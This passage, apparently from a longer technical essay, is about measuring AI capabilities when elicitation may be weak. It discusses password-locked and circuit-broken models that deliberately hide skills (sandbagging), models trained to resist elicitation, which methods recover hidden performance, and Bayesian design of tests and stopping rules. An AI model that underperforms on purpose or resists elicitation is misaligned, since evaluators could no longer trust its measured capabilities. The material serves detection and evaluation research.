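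In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models with about seven billion parameters on coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiques of faulty code. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance when the answers were long. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each demonstration carries less information. Demonstrations from one part of a locked domain usually unlocked the rest, but those from a domain the researchers hadn't locked did little.

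They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell whether an answer is right. Its success depended on how well the locked model performed without the password. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a very weak model, so it produced few correct answers for training to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) added "circuit-broken" models, which are harder to elicit hidden capabilities from. They are trained to change their internal representations, as well as their answers, when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden capability of both kinds of model, while steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it runs, failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. The paper therefore recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators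 can do it.

Later results complicate that advice. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tried several methods on both kinds of model, starting from a base and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer for it. Five-shot prompting puts five solved examples in the prompt. Noise injection adds random numbers to the weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small set of extra weights. The last row shows the paper's own method, which trains adjustments to a few attention heads, components that move information between words. It picks the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms.

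| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five-shot prompting | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise injection | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning (all weights) | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
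| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

These are raw scores, and converting them to detection rates would require each model's score with its password. The order of the methods is still informative. Five-shot prompting scored about twice as high as fine-tuning all the weights on the password-locked base model, but less than half as high on the circuit-broken base model. An evaluator who used one of these models as the control would have picked a poor method for the other, even though both started from the same model.

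*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that noise injection raised the scores of password-locked models and of models told to underperform, though by varying amounts. But in the 2026 comparison, noise injection had the lowest score in every column.

Elicitation results can also fail to transfer between ordinary models. The 2026 paper also instructed unmodified models to underperform on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Five-shot prompting raised the score of Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% but lowered that of Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised Mistral-24B to an average of 68% and Qwen3-32B to an average of 64%, but the Qwen3-32B scores had a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs. A single fine-tuning run is therefore one draw of e, however many questions the evaluator asks afterwards.

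Some methods do much better. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) intervened on models' internal activations and recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance on eleven password-locked models. On code generation, the method worked for three models specialised in code but recovered little from a general-purpose one.

The share of the gap recovered differs from e. If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with its password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the gap, but e is 50/60, or 0.83. A detection rate can be fairly high on a multiple-choice test even when elicitation has recovered nothing, because a locked model may still guess a quarter of the answers correctly.

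Elicitation can also raise a score above what the password unlocks. In the auditing game described earlier, Taylor and colleagues trained one model to underperform only on hacking challenges. The password raised the model's score by 13 percentage points, while fine-tuning on one demonstration raised it by about 35. Some models that weren't hiding anything also gained 10 points on certain tasks. On tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after training, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

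These gains show why an evaluator also needs a negative control, a model known to lack the capability. If θ covers attackers who can fine-tune, a skill the model learns from one demonstration counts towards θ, whether or not the model had it before, but a memorised sequence of moves doesn't. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model was hiding a capability has to subtract what the training taught it. Taylor's auditors found this hard, and classified only one of five models correctly before they could train them and two of five afterwards.

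### Does trained-in hiding resemble ordinary under-elicitation?

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why results from password-locked models may not carry over to models with real hidden capabilities. A locked model can follow a simple rule about whether the password is present, whereas real capabilities may be hidden in ways that depend on context. The researchers also trained their models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have left the skill unusually easy to recover. When they instead trained small models from scratch to be locked on a toy task, unlocking them took two to four times as much data. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag on their own.

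When a model has been trained to hide a capability, the hiding can also be harder to undo than any an evaluator would ordinarily meet. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, tested seven elicitation protocols on models that withhold software vulnerabilities. The base model found 71.2% of the hard vulnerabilities. A password-locked version reported between 0.7% and 61.4% of them, depending on the protocol, while a version trained to resist elicitation never reported more than 7.8%. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) similarly reports that researchers can train models to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, though fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovers the skill.

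A detection rate measured on a model organism depends heavily on how its makers trained it. The training can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows pairs of models that display the target behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in general chat ability. If an evaluator fails to elicit anything from a damaged control, the capability may be gone, so it is worth first checking the control's score with the password.

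A more basic problem is that password-locked models hide their capabilities, whereas the models in the best-documented cases of under-elicitation, such as Meta's cyber tests and the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, weren't hiding anything. Greenblatt and colleagues say that password-locked models only test whether a method reveals capabilities that some prompt could reach, so they may reveal little about gains from tools or further fine-tuning. A better control for a missing tool is a model that solves the task when it has the tool. A better control for a weak scaffold is a model that another team has already got to succeed.

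Redwood Research is more optimistic about controls for sandbagging itself. It argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, so fine-tuning should be able to teach it with few examples, whatever mechanism causes the underperformance. If so, success on a few varied models would be fairly strong evidence. But the varied results for fine-tuning in the table above suggest that this argument needs more support, at least when there are only a few demonstrations.

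Redwood worries more about what it calls "boring failures". A model might perform worse by imitating human demonstrations than by using its own strategy, which may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. Redwood also points out that a stress test can only show whether elicitation recovers performance up to a level someone has already observed.

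A 5% chance of non-transfer therefore seems too low for an evaluator who has tried only one kind of control. At 20%, the ratio for the 20 failures is 1/105, which still lowers the estimate in the running case from 10% to 0.11%. This is much better than having no control, if a failure to transfer leaves e uncertain rather than zero.

### Running the control as an experiment

A control run is an elicitation experiment, so AISI's checklist for such experiments applies. The checklist includes setting an appropriate baseline, choosing a specific type of analysis, running a pilot study, allowing for differences between training and test data, and making sure that no answers leak from one to the other. The last check is meant to catch problems like the tic-tac-toe result. The pilot is a good time to run the controls because the evaluator can still change the method.

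The checklist also covers how to find and fix egregious failures, whether the model uses its tools properly, and whether any prompting techniques remain untried. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms. This is a problem for positive controls, because they measure the detection rate of a particular procedure. If a team spends a week improving its prompts for the control and an afternoon on the target, the e measured on the control will be too high for the target. The team should write the procedure down before starting, including how much time it will spend on each model and what it will do when a run fails.

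### Varying the strength of elicitation

Evaluators can also learn about e from the target itself by varying how hard they try. Let s be the strength of the elicitation, such as the number of demonstrations or the hours of work on a scaffold. A simple curve with diminishing returns is

success rate = θ × (1 − exp(−λs))

The part in brackets is e. It is 0 with no elicitation and approaches 1 as s grows, at a rate set by λ (lambda).

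Results at one elicitation strength can't separate θ from λ. At s = 1, the success rate is 18.1% both for a model with θ = 1 and λ = 0.2 and for one with θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.45. The two curves diverge at greater strengths because the second model's success rate levels off near 50%, while the first's keeps rising toward 100%.

How many attempts it takes to tell them apart depends on the average evidence in each attempt. If the true success rate is p and the rival curve predicts q, an attempt adds on average

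p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the curves. The table shows how many attempts bring this total to ln 20, which corresponds to a ratio of 20 to 1, when θ is really 1.

| Strength s | Success rate if θ = 1, λ = 0.2 | Success rate if θ = 0.5, λ = 0.45 | Attempts for an expected 20:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.1% | 18.1% | About 130 million |
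| 2 | 33.0% | 29.7% | About 1,170 |
| 4 | 55.1% | 41.7% | About 84 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 48.6% | About 15 |

Even if an attempt at s = 4 costs twice as much as one at s = 2, the stronger test costs about one-seventh as much overall. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore make fewer attempts at much greater strength, as long as there are some lower-strength results to compare them with.

In reality the evaluator has to choose among all possible pairs of θ and λ, not just two. With success rates r₁ at s = 1 and r₂ at s = 2, the ratio r₂/r₁ equals 1 + exp(−λ), and solving for θ gives

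θ = r₁² / (2r₁ − r₂)

With r₁ = 18.1% and r₂ = 29.7%, θ is 0.50. If r₂ were 28%, θ would be 0.40. The standard error after 500 attempts at s = 2 is about 2 percentage points, so sampling error could easily produce that 1.7-point difference. Two strengths identify θ in principle, but the estimate may be useless if they are close together.

*Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (Kostanian and Beklaryan, 2026) uses the same curve for how people learn from practice, in a model that also includes forgetting. The researchers recovered every parameter almost exactly in simulations where learners rested at times and practised each concept separately, by varying amounts. They couldn't do so from records of real learners' unplanned practice. Their estimated forgetting rates correlated at 0.83 with the difficulty of each topic, but the correlation survived when they scrambled the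 order of the data, so it wasn't good evidence that the estimates were right.

Evaluators face the same problem if they collect scores from different teams that each made whatever effort they happened to make. Choosing the elicitation strengths deliberately is better. An easy scrambling test is to shuffle the strengths among the results and estimate θ again. If the estimate barely changes, it didn't come from the model's response to elicitation.

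The weakest point of this design is what happens at the top of the curve. A method may never reveal more than some share c of what the model can do, however much effort goes into it:

success rate = θ × c × (1 − exp(−λs))

Varying s lets an evaluator estimate λ and the product θ × c, but not θ and c separately, because the success rate levels off at θ × c. If c is below 1, an evaluator who assumes it is 1 will attribute the method's limit to the model and underestimate θ.

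Greenblatt and colleagues saw this happen with models whose true capability they knew. On code critiques, fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations was hardly better than on four, and accuracy remained well below what the models achieved with the password. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often levelled off far below the password level, no matter how many demonstrations they used. They say this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which involved fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

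Trying a second elicitation method can reveal that a plateau was caused by the first method rather than by the model's capability. If the success rate levels off at 40% with prompting and 70% with fine-tuning, the 40% was a limit of prompting. If it levels off at 40% with both, the evaluator has better evidence that the model's capability, θ, is about 0.4, though both methods could lack the same tool that the model needs.

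The curve can also give a wrong estimate of θ when tasks respond to elicitation at different speeds. Suppose a model could eventually do every task, so θ is 1, but λ is 1 for half of them and 0.05 for the rest. The average success rate is 34% at s = 1 and 48% at s = 2, so the formula gives an estimate of 0.58 for θ. A third test at s = 4 would be unlikely to reveal the error, since the fitted curve predicts 56% and the true rate is 58%. Fitting a separate curve to each type of task would help, if the evaluator can tell the types apart.

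None of this works if every attempt fails, because that result fits both a θ of zero and a λ too small to notice. In the running case, the evaluator would first have to find an easier version of the task on which the model sometimes succeeds.

### Repeat attempts on many tasks

Null results are also ambiguous when ecologists survey ponds for a frog, because the frog may be absent or may have stayed quiet that day. A 2002 statistical model by MacKenzie and colleagues separates these possibilities by using repeat visits to the same ponds. In a capability evaluation, tasks correspond to ponds and attempts to visits, so θ is the share of tasks that the AI can do, and e is the chance that an attempt on one of those tasks succeeds.

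Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 attempts. One attempt at each of 500 tasks might give 75 successes, which shows only that θ × e is 0.15. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would give about the same number of successes, but now their distribution is informative:

- If θ is 0.15 and e is 1, the model solves 15 tasks, each of them five times.
- If θ is 0.5 and e is 0.3, it solves about 42 tasks at least once.
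- If θ is 1 and e is 0.15, it solves about 56 tasks at least once.

In general, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in K attempts is θ × (1 − (1 − e)ᴷ), and the overall success rate is θ × e, which gives two equations for two unknowns. The tasks that the model has solved act as positive controls for the ones it hasn't. A task with at least one genuine success is within the model's ability, so its failures can be used to estimate e.

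The formulas work only if e is the same for every task the model can do. Suppose the model can do the 50 tasks with an e of 0.3 and another 40 that it solves on only 2% of attempts. The evaluator should then expect about 45 solved tasks and 79 successful attempts. The formulas would give an e of 0.28 and a θ of 0.56, when θ is really 0.9, because results on the 40 hard-to-elicit tasks look almost the same as results on tasks the model can't do.

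This assumption is most doubtful for dangerous tasks, where it matters most. A model may refuse or underperform only on those tasks, as one of Taylor's models did on hacking challenges. The value of e estimated from the other tasks it solved would then be far too high. False successes are also a problem, because one is enough to count a task as within the model's ability.

### Two methods and two groups

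Comparing the results of two elicitation methods gives another estimate of how many tasks both missed. Suppose method A solves 40 of 100 tasks, method B solves 30, and 24 of those are solved by both. Assume that there are no false successes and that, on the tasks the model can do, whether A succeeds doesn't depend on whether B does. A solved 24 of the 30 tasks that B solved, so A solves about 80% of the tasks the model can do. Since A solved 40 tasks, the model can do about 50. The two methods solved 46 between them, so they both missed about four.

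Now suppose the model could do another 40 tasks with a tool that neither method supplied. The results and the estimate of 50 would stay the same, but the correct answer would be 90.

Hui and Walter's design, published in 1980, also allows for false positives. It applies two imperfect tests to two populations, as in Gustafson's study of exposure to a hazard. In an evaluation, the tests could be two elicitation methods and the populations two groups of models, perhaps an older and a newer generation that evaluators have tested with the same methods. There are six unknowns:

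- the share of models with the capability in each group (two)
- each method's detection rate (two)
- each method's rate of false successes (two)

Each group supplies three independent proportions, so two groups are enough to solve for the unknowns if the capability is more common in one than in the other. A second solution swaps the capable and incapable models, but the evaluator can rule it out by assuming that each method succeeds more often on capable models.

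Each method's detection rate and false-success rate must be the same in both groups, which is questionable when newer models need different scaffolds. The methods must also be conditionally independent, meaning that among capable models, and separately among incapable ones, success with A doesn't change the probability of success with B.

A shared blind spot violates the second assumption, but the test results don't show it. Suppose that 30% of the older models and 60% of the newer ones have the capability, but that neither method can reveal it in a third of the capable models in each group. Those models produce the same results as incapable ones, so the equations count them as incapable and give shares of 20% and 40%. This solution fits all six proportions perfectly, and larger groups would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

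Adding a third group of models supplies three more proportions but only one more unknown, which leaves two proportions to test the assumptions. This test would also miss the shared blind spot, because lower estimates of each group's share of capable models would still fit the data. It could still catch other faults, such as a detection rate that differs between groups.

Sample size is a further obstacle. Gustafson's estimates were imprecise even with 2,000 people, and evaluators have far fewer frontier models to test. Testing one model on an easier and a harder set of tasks would be more practical, though a method may well detect capability more reliably on easy tasks than on hard ones. If the evaluator can use only two methods, they should differ in what they change, such as a well-equipped scaffold and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations.

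## Choosing the next test and deciding when to stop

Controls, stronger elicitation and second methods all cost money, and an evaluator can rarely afford every one. Bayesian experimental design offers a way to choose among them one test at a time, using the results so far. The evaluator repeats these steps:

1. Hold a joint posterior, which gives a probability to every combination of θ and e, with a separate e for each method.
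2. For each available test, use the joint posterior to predict how probable each outcome is.
3. Work out how much uncertainty about θ would remain after each outcome, and average over the outcomes.
4. Run the test that promises the most for its cost, then update the joint posterior.
5. Stop when no remaining test is worth its cost.

The usual measure for step 3 is the expected information gain, which is the entropy of θ before the test minus the average entropy of θ after it.

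### The choice after twenty failures

In the running example, after 20 failures with one method and with a uniform prior for e, the probability that the model has the capability is 0.53%, or odds of 1 to 189. Another 20 failures with the same method would multiply those odds by 21/41, while five failures with a new, independent method would multiply them by 1/6. The old method would need 105 more failures to match that, since 21/(21 + 105) is 1/6.

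The expected information gain also allows for the chance of a success. At a probability of 0.53%, the entropy of θ is 0.0474 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. One attempt with the new method has a 0.26% chance of succeeding, which would settle the question. Otherwise it fails, leaving 0.0264 bits. The expected gain is therefore

0.0474 − 0.9974 × 0.0264 ≈ 0.021 bits

The table compares this with three other tests. The control is a model with a θ of 1, and the evaluator is certain that detection rates transfer from it to the target.

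| Next test | Expected gain about θ (bits) | Expected gain about θ and all detection rates (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One more attempt with the old method | 0.0018 | 0.0020 |
| One attempt with the new method | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| One control run with the old method | 0.0038 | 0.28 |
| One control run with the new method | 0 | 0.28 |

The new method is by far the best choice for learning about θ. An evaluator would learn more overall from a control run, because there is far more left to learn about the detection rates than about θ, but most of that knowledge would not help decide whether the model is dangerous.

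Statisticians call a quantity like e a nuisance parameter because it affects the results but isn't what they want to know. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, the best design for one quantity of interest can differ drastically from the best design for all the parameters together. *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) gives a toy example in which the researcher chooses one setting between 0 and 1. The best setting is 1 for learning the parameter of interest and 1/2 for learning all the parameters.

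The control run with the old method still provides information about θ. If the capability is present, the 20 failures are evidence that the method is weak, so it has only a 1 in 22 chance of succeeding on the control. If the capability is absent, the failures provide no evidence about the method, and the chance is still 1 in 2. A success on the control would therefore divide the odds of the capability by 11. Before those 20 failures, the same control run would have had an expected gain of zero for θ.

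The zero in the last row shows a weakness of looking only one test ahead. A control run with the new method provides no immediate evidence about θ, but it changes how much evidence later failures provide. After one success on the control, five failures on the target would multiply the odds by 1/21 instead of 1/6. An evaluator whose control runs cost much less than target runs should compare short sequences of tests, not just single ones.

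Evaluators may also have reason to study e more than these figures suggest. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) shows that a wrong prior for a nuisance parameter can leave a learner's beliefs about the target parameter further from the truth than they were before seeing the data. An evaluator who assumes a detection rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.02 faces this problem if the model has the capability. Sloman and colleagues conclude that learners face a dilemma over whether to spend a limited budget on the target or the nuisance parameters.

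The target should still be θ, but the evaluator should calculate the expected gains under more than one prior for e. If the best test depends on the prior, learning about e may be worth the money.

### Comparing value with cost

Bits are useful for ranking tests, but to decide whether any test is worth running, the evaluator needs to know how likely the result is to change a decision and how much the change would save.

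Suppose that releasing a model with the capability would cause $100 million of harm, and that safeguards costing $2 million would prevent all of it. If the model has a 0.53% probability of having the capability, the expected harm is about $530,000, so the developer would release it without safeguards. A successful attempt would lead the developer to add them, saving $98 million. Five attempts with the new method have a 0.44% chance of producing a success, so they are worth about $430,000. Twenty more attempts with the old method have a 0.26% chance and are worth about $250,000.

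If the new method costs $100,000 to build and old attempts cost almost nothing, the new method is better by about $80,000. If it costs $200,000, the old method is slightly better. That result depends on the uniform prior for e, under which the old method would eventually reveal any capability. If the old method had a substantial probability of a blind spot, more attempts with it would be worth much less.

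### What a failed search leaves behind

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, is a real case like the earlier example of a missing plane. Searchers listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone and colleagues (2014) describe how they combined the evidence from this and later failed searches into a map of where the wreckage might be. The 2011 search began at the centre of the map and soon found the wreckage in an area that the acoustic search had covered thoroughly, so both beacons had probably failed.

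The state of the beacons corresponds to e, and the location of the wreckage to θ. Suppose searchers start with a 50% chance that the wreckage is in the area they are about to search and a 20% chance that both beacons have failed. If a beacon is working in that area, they have a 90% chance of hearing it. If they hear nothing, the probability that the wreckage is there should fall to 22%. Searchers who assume that the beacons work would put it at 9%.

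They then have to decide how to continue the search. Listening again over the same area would have a 5.6% chance of finding the wreckage, because if the wreckage is there, its beacons have most likely failed. A method that doesn't need beacons and detects wreckage 90% of the time would have a 20% chance. So the best next step may be to search the same area with different equipment, and an evaluator may likewise do best to test the same capability with a different method.

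Stone's team gave the French investigators two maps, one assuming the beacons had worked and one assuming they had failed. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concedes that a joint posterior covering both possibilities would have been better. An evaluator who reports separate estimates for "good elicitation" and "poor elicitation" likewise leaves the reader to work out how to combine them.

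Stone and colleagues claim that the failure to use Bayesian planning in 2010 delayed the discovery of the wreckage by up to a year. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, is less sure that a Bayesian analysis of the information behind an earlier search would have produced a different search area. He points out that the successful search also used different technology, partly because too much time had passed to expect the beacons to be working. The case is good evidence that planners should consider equipment failure, but it does less to show how much time Bayesian planning saved.

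Unlike the wreckage, which had to be somewhere, a capability may be absent, in which case no amount of searching will find it.

### How a tester can stop learning

Suppose an evaluator tries two elicitation methods once each and then always uses the one with the better average. Method A succeeds 20% of the time and method B 60%. There is an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4) that A succeeds on its first attempt and B fails. B's average is then zero and A's always stays above zero, so the evaluator never tries B again. After a million attempts, the evaluator knows only that θ is at least 0.2, even though a few more attempts with B would have shown that it is at least 0.6.

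Economists call this incomplete learning, and statisticians study it in "bandit" problems, where someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) analyse the rule of always choosing the option that looks best now. They prove that this rule can get permanently stuck on an inferior option if there is a "decoy", a false account of the rewards in which that option is best and its average reward is correct. In the example, the decoy is the belief that A succeeds 20% of the time and B does worse, and results from A will never contradict it.

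The greedy rule works only if learning the true average of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. Elicitation rarely meets this condition, because a low success rate with one method can't show whether a better one exists.

An evaluator who chooses tests by their expected information is less exposed to this trap, but budgets, convenience and comparability also affect the choice. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) describes an economic example from 1984 in which even careful Bayesian updating can stall. A seller quotes a price to each customer and knows that one of two straight lines describes how the chance of a sale falls as the price rises, but not which one. The lines cross at one price, where a sale is equally likely under both. If the seller's beliefs make that price look the most profitable, the seller will keep charging it and never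 learn which line is correct.

The two elicitation curves in the previous section cross in the same way. At a strength of 1, a model with a θ of 1 and a model with a θ of 0.5 both succeeded 18.1% of the time. A developer who always tests at that strength, perhaps to keep scores comparable with older ones, could never tell the two models apart.

Beliefs can also drift towards a point where learning stops. Loertscher and McLennan describe a "stochastic ratchet effect", in which tests become less informative as beliefs approach that point. Suppose each result either halves the distance to the point or increases it by half, with equal probability. The expected distance doesn't change, but one result of each kind leaves beliefs at 75% of their original distance. Over many tests, beliefs therefore usually move closer to the point, even though each update is correct.

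A rational tester can end up in such a trap. Loertscher and McLennan prove that these traps can persist even when the decision maker values future knowledge, provided they discount the future heavily enough. They place their result alongside Rothschild's 1974 work on bandits and Easley and Kiefer's 1988 work on learning. An evaluator under pressure to approve one release has little reason to run tests that would help only with later releases, so an organisation has good reason to fund those tests separately.

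### What deliberate variation costs

The standard remedy is to make some choices that don't look best at the time. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace this "forced exploration" to the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1952. They study decision makers who repeatedly estimate an unknown quantity and act as though the estimate were certain. The estimates can settle on a wrong value. Small, deliberate changes to the actions can prevent this, but similar changes in the unknown quantity itself may not. By analogy, an evaluator who uses the same elicitation on each new model shouldn't rely on differences between the models to reveal the elicitation's weaknesses.

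Keskin and Zeevi also show that a decision maker can avoid the trap without forced exploration by limiting how much past data each estimate uses. This seems less suitable for capability tests, because old successes are still proof of what a model can do.

Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can be wasteful or risky for the current user while mainly benefiting later ones, and that it complicates the system. In a capability evaluation, nobody depends on the outcome of an individual attempt, so the main drawbacks are the computing power used and the labour of building another method.

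Once a second method exists, trying it can make the estimate for the first only slightly less precise. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 attempts and uses 900 for method A and 100 for method B. If B turns out to be useless, the standard error of A's 20% success rate rises from 1.26 to 1.33 percentage points, compared with using all 1,000 attempts on A. If B's true success rate is 60%, its 100 attempts will produce about 60 successes, and the evaluator will know to switch.

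### Automated adaptive tests

*Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing* (Das and Gupta, 2026) automates parts of this procedure. Its method identifies which of several known language models a user is talking to. Before the conversation, it chooses a set of prompts or tasks that distinguishes every pair of models at the lowest cost. It then sends these one at a time, updates the probability of each model, and stops when one is probable enough. The method allows choosing the prompt with the highest expected information gain, though Das and Gupta don't claim this is optimal.

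They also prove an upper limit on how many tests are necessary. For two candidates, an error rate of δ requires at most

(8/η²) × ln(1/δ)

tests, rounded up, where η measures how differently the candidates respond. When the only responses are success and failure, η is twice the gap between the success rates. For the two elicitation curves and a 5% error rate, the limit is about 5,500 attempts at a strength of 2 but only 62 at a strength of 8. At a strength of 1, η is zero and the formula gives no limit.

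Das and Gupta assume that the list of candidates is complete and that evaluators can sample each one in advance to learn how it responds. Uncertainty about elicitation breaks both assumptions. One candidate is the model with a capability that the evaluator's methods miss, and nobody can sample that candidate. If the evaluator leaves it off the list, the probabilities will still add up to 1, and testing will make the evaluator confident in one of the remaining candidates. Treating each pair of θ and e as a candidate would complete the list, but tests with one method still couldn't distinguish pairs with the same product.

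Adaptive benchmarks choose questions to suit the model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, first fitted an item response model to results from 102 language models. Their method then gives a new model whichever question is most informative at its current estimated ability:

information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here, a is how sharply the question separates models, and p is the predicted chance of a correct answer. The information is greatest when p is 50%, so strong models get hard questions and weak models get easy ones. On MMLU, choosing questions this way used fifty times fewer questions than random sampling and gave more valid and less variable results.

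The method holds the question parameters fixed and treats answers as independent once ability is known. It has no separate term for elicitation, so poor elicitation looks like low ability. Suppose a model's ability is 2 on the log-odds scale, but weak elicitation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.5 on every question. The model will answer questions of difficulty 2 correctly 18% of the time instead of 50%. The method will then select questions of difficulty around 0.5 and efficiently estimate an ability of 0.5. It will also stop using the hard questions, which may be the ones that reveal a dangerous capability.

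Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that a test of an AI agent measures a model combined with a scaffold, so the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold. An adaptive test of a dangerous capability should therefore select the elicitation method as well as the question, and use more than one method on the hardest tasks.

### When the posterior is low enough

An evaluator may decide to stop at the first success or when the probability of the capability falls to 1%. In the running case, with a 10% prior and a uniform prior for e, ten failures bring the probability down to 1%. The posterior is the same whether the evaluator planned ten attempts or decided to stop after the tenth failure, as long as the decision depended only on the recorded results. This is because the probability of those results, given θ and e, doesn't depend on the evaluator's plans.

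No testing schedule can make a model look safer on average. Suppose the probability that a model has a dangerous capability starts at 10%. There is a 91% chance that all ten attempts to elicit it fail, which would lower the probability to 1%, and a 9% chance that at least one succeeds, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average is still 10%. Loertscher and McLennan note that this holds for Bayesian updating in general.

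Das and Gupta prove that stopping at a chosen level of confidence keeps the overall error rate below the corresponding limit. Here, 1% of the models that pass would have the capability. But this figure is an average over the evaluator's priors, and a regulator may care more about how often a dangerous model would pass. If the capability is present, the chance of ten failures is 9.1% on average, but it is 11% if e is 0.2 and 82% if e is 0.02.

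*Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2025) describes how to calculate such rates by averaging over a "design prior", which expresses uncertainty about the true values when planning a study. An evaluator can use a pessimistic design prior to check a stopping rule before testing begins. For example, if e is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, a model with the capability would pass 42% of the time.

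Error rates also depend on when the evaluator looks at the results. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20%, and it passes the test if no more than 10% of its attempts succeed. It would pass a fixed test of 20 attempts 21% of the time. If the evaluator may also stop after ten attempts when at most one has succeeded, it would pass 41% of the time. The posterior is still correct for a given prior and set of results, but anyone who reports an error rate has to calculate it for the stopping rule they used.

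In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) propose a rule with three outcomes for software that lands aircraft. Testers approve the software if it probably meets a required success rate, reject it if it probably doesn't, and otherwise continue testing. Jiang and Yang treat simulated landings as independent given the software's true success rate, and say that correlated or adaptive trials need a different formula.

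Testing under a rule of this kind may never end. With a 30% blind-spot probability, repeated failures can't lower the probability of the capability below 3.2%, so that method can't reach a 1% threshold. Das and Gupta's guarantee applies only when testing is certain to finish. An evaluator also needs the option to stop without a conclusion and report that the available methods couldn't reach the threshold.

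### Predictable failures

When another failure barely lowers the probability of the capability, further tests with the same method would add little evidence, but the capability may still be present. Suppose the evaluator stops as soon as a failure lowers the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points. With a uniform prior for e, the evaluator stops after ten failures, when the probability is 1.0%. With a 30% blind-spot probability, the evaluator stops after eight, when it is 4.0%.

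After 1,000 failures under the uniform prior, a model with the capability would fail its next attempt 99.9% of the time and a model without it would always fail, so another failure provides almost no evidence about whether the model has the capability. The evaluator's posterior already includes the earlier failures. Loertscher and McLennan describe a similar effect when someone has long had to repeat one action. The only theories left are those that fit the action's familiar results, so repeating it does little to distinguish between them.

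Before running another batch of attempts, an evaluator can estimate the probability that they would all fail even if the model had the capability. For 20 more attempts after 1,000 failures, that probability is 98%, so 20 more failures would lower the odds that the capability is present by only 2%. For five attempts with a new, independent method, the probability is 17%, so five failures would lower the odds by 83%.

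## Telling model progress from better elicitation over time

Developers and governments also judge how fast AI is advancing by comparing the scores of successive models on capability tests. But between tests, evaluators also write better scaffolds, allow larger budgets and learn which prompts work, so part of any rise in scores may come from better elicitation. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) describe separating real change from measurement artefacts as the core challenge in tracking an ability that changes over time, in students as well as AI systems.

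### One series of scores

A state-space model describes hidden quantities that change over time, along with measurements that depend on them. Let aₜ be the ability of the newest model at time t, minus the difficulty of the tasks, and let bₜ be the strength of the elicitation. Both are in log-odds, with full elicitation at 0, as in the additive model. If the tasks stay the same,

ability: aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + g + random change

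elicitation: bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + h + random change

score: yₜ = aₜ + bₜ + sampling error

where g and h are the average gains per generation. As with a single score, a higher aₜ and an equally lower bₜ would give the same result, and here the difference can change from one date to the next. One series of scores therefore identifies only the sum of ability and elicitation. A long series gives a good estimate of g + h but not of g or h.

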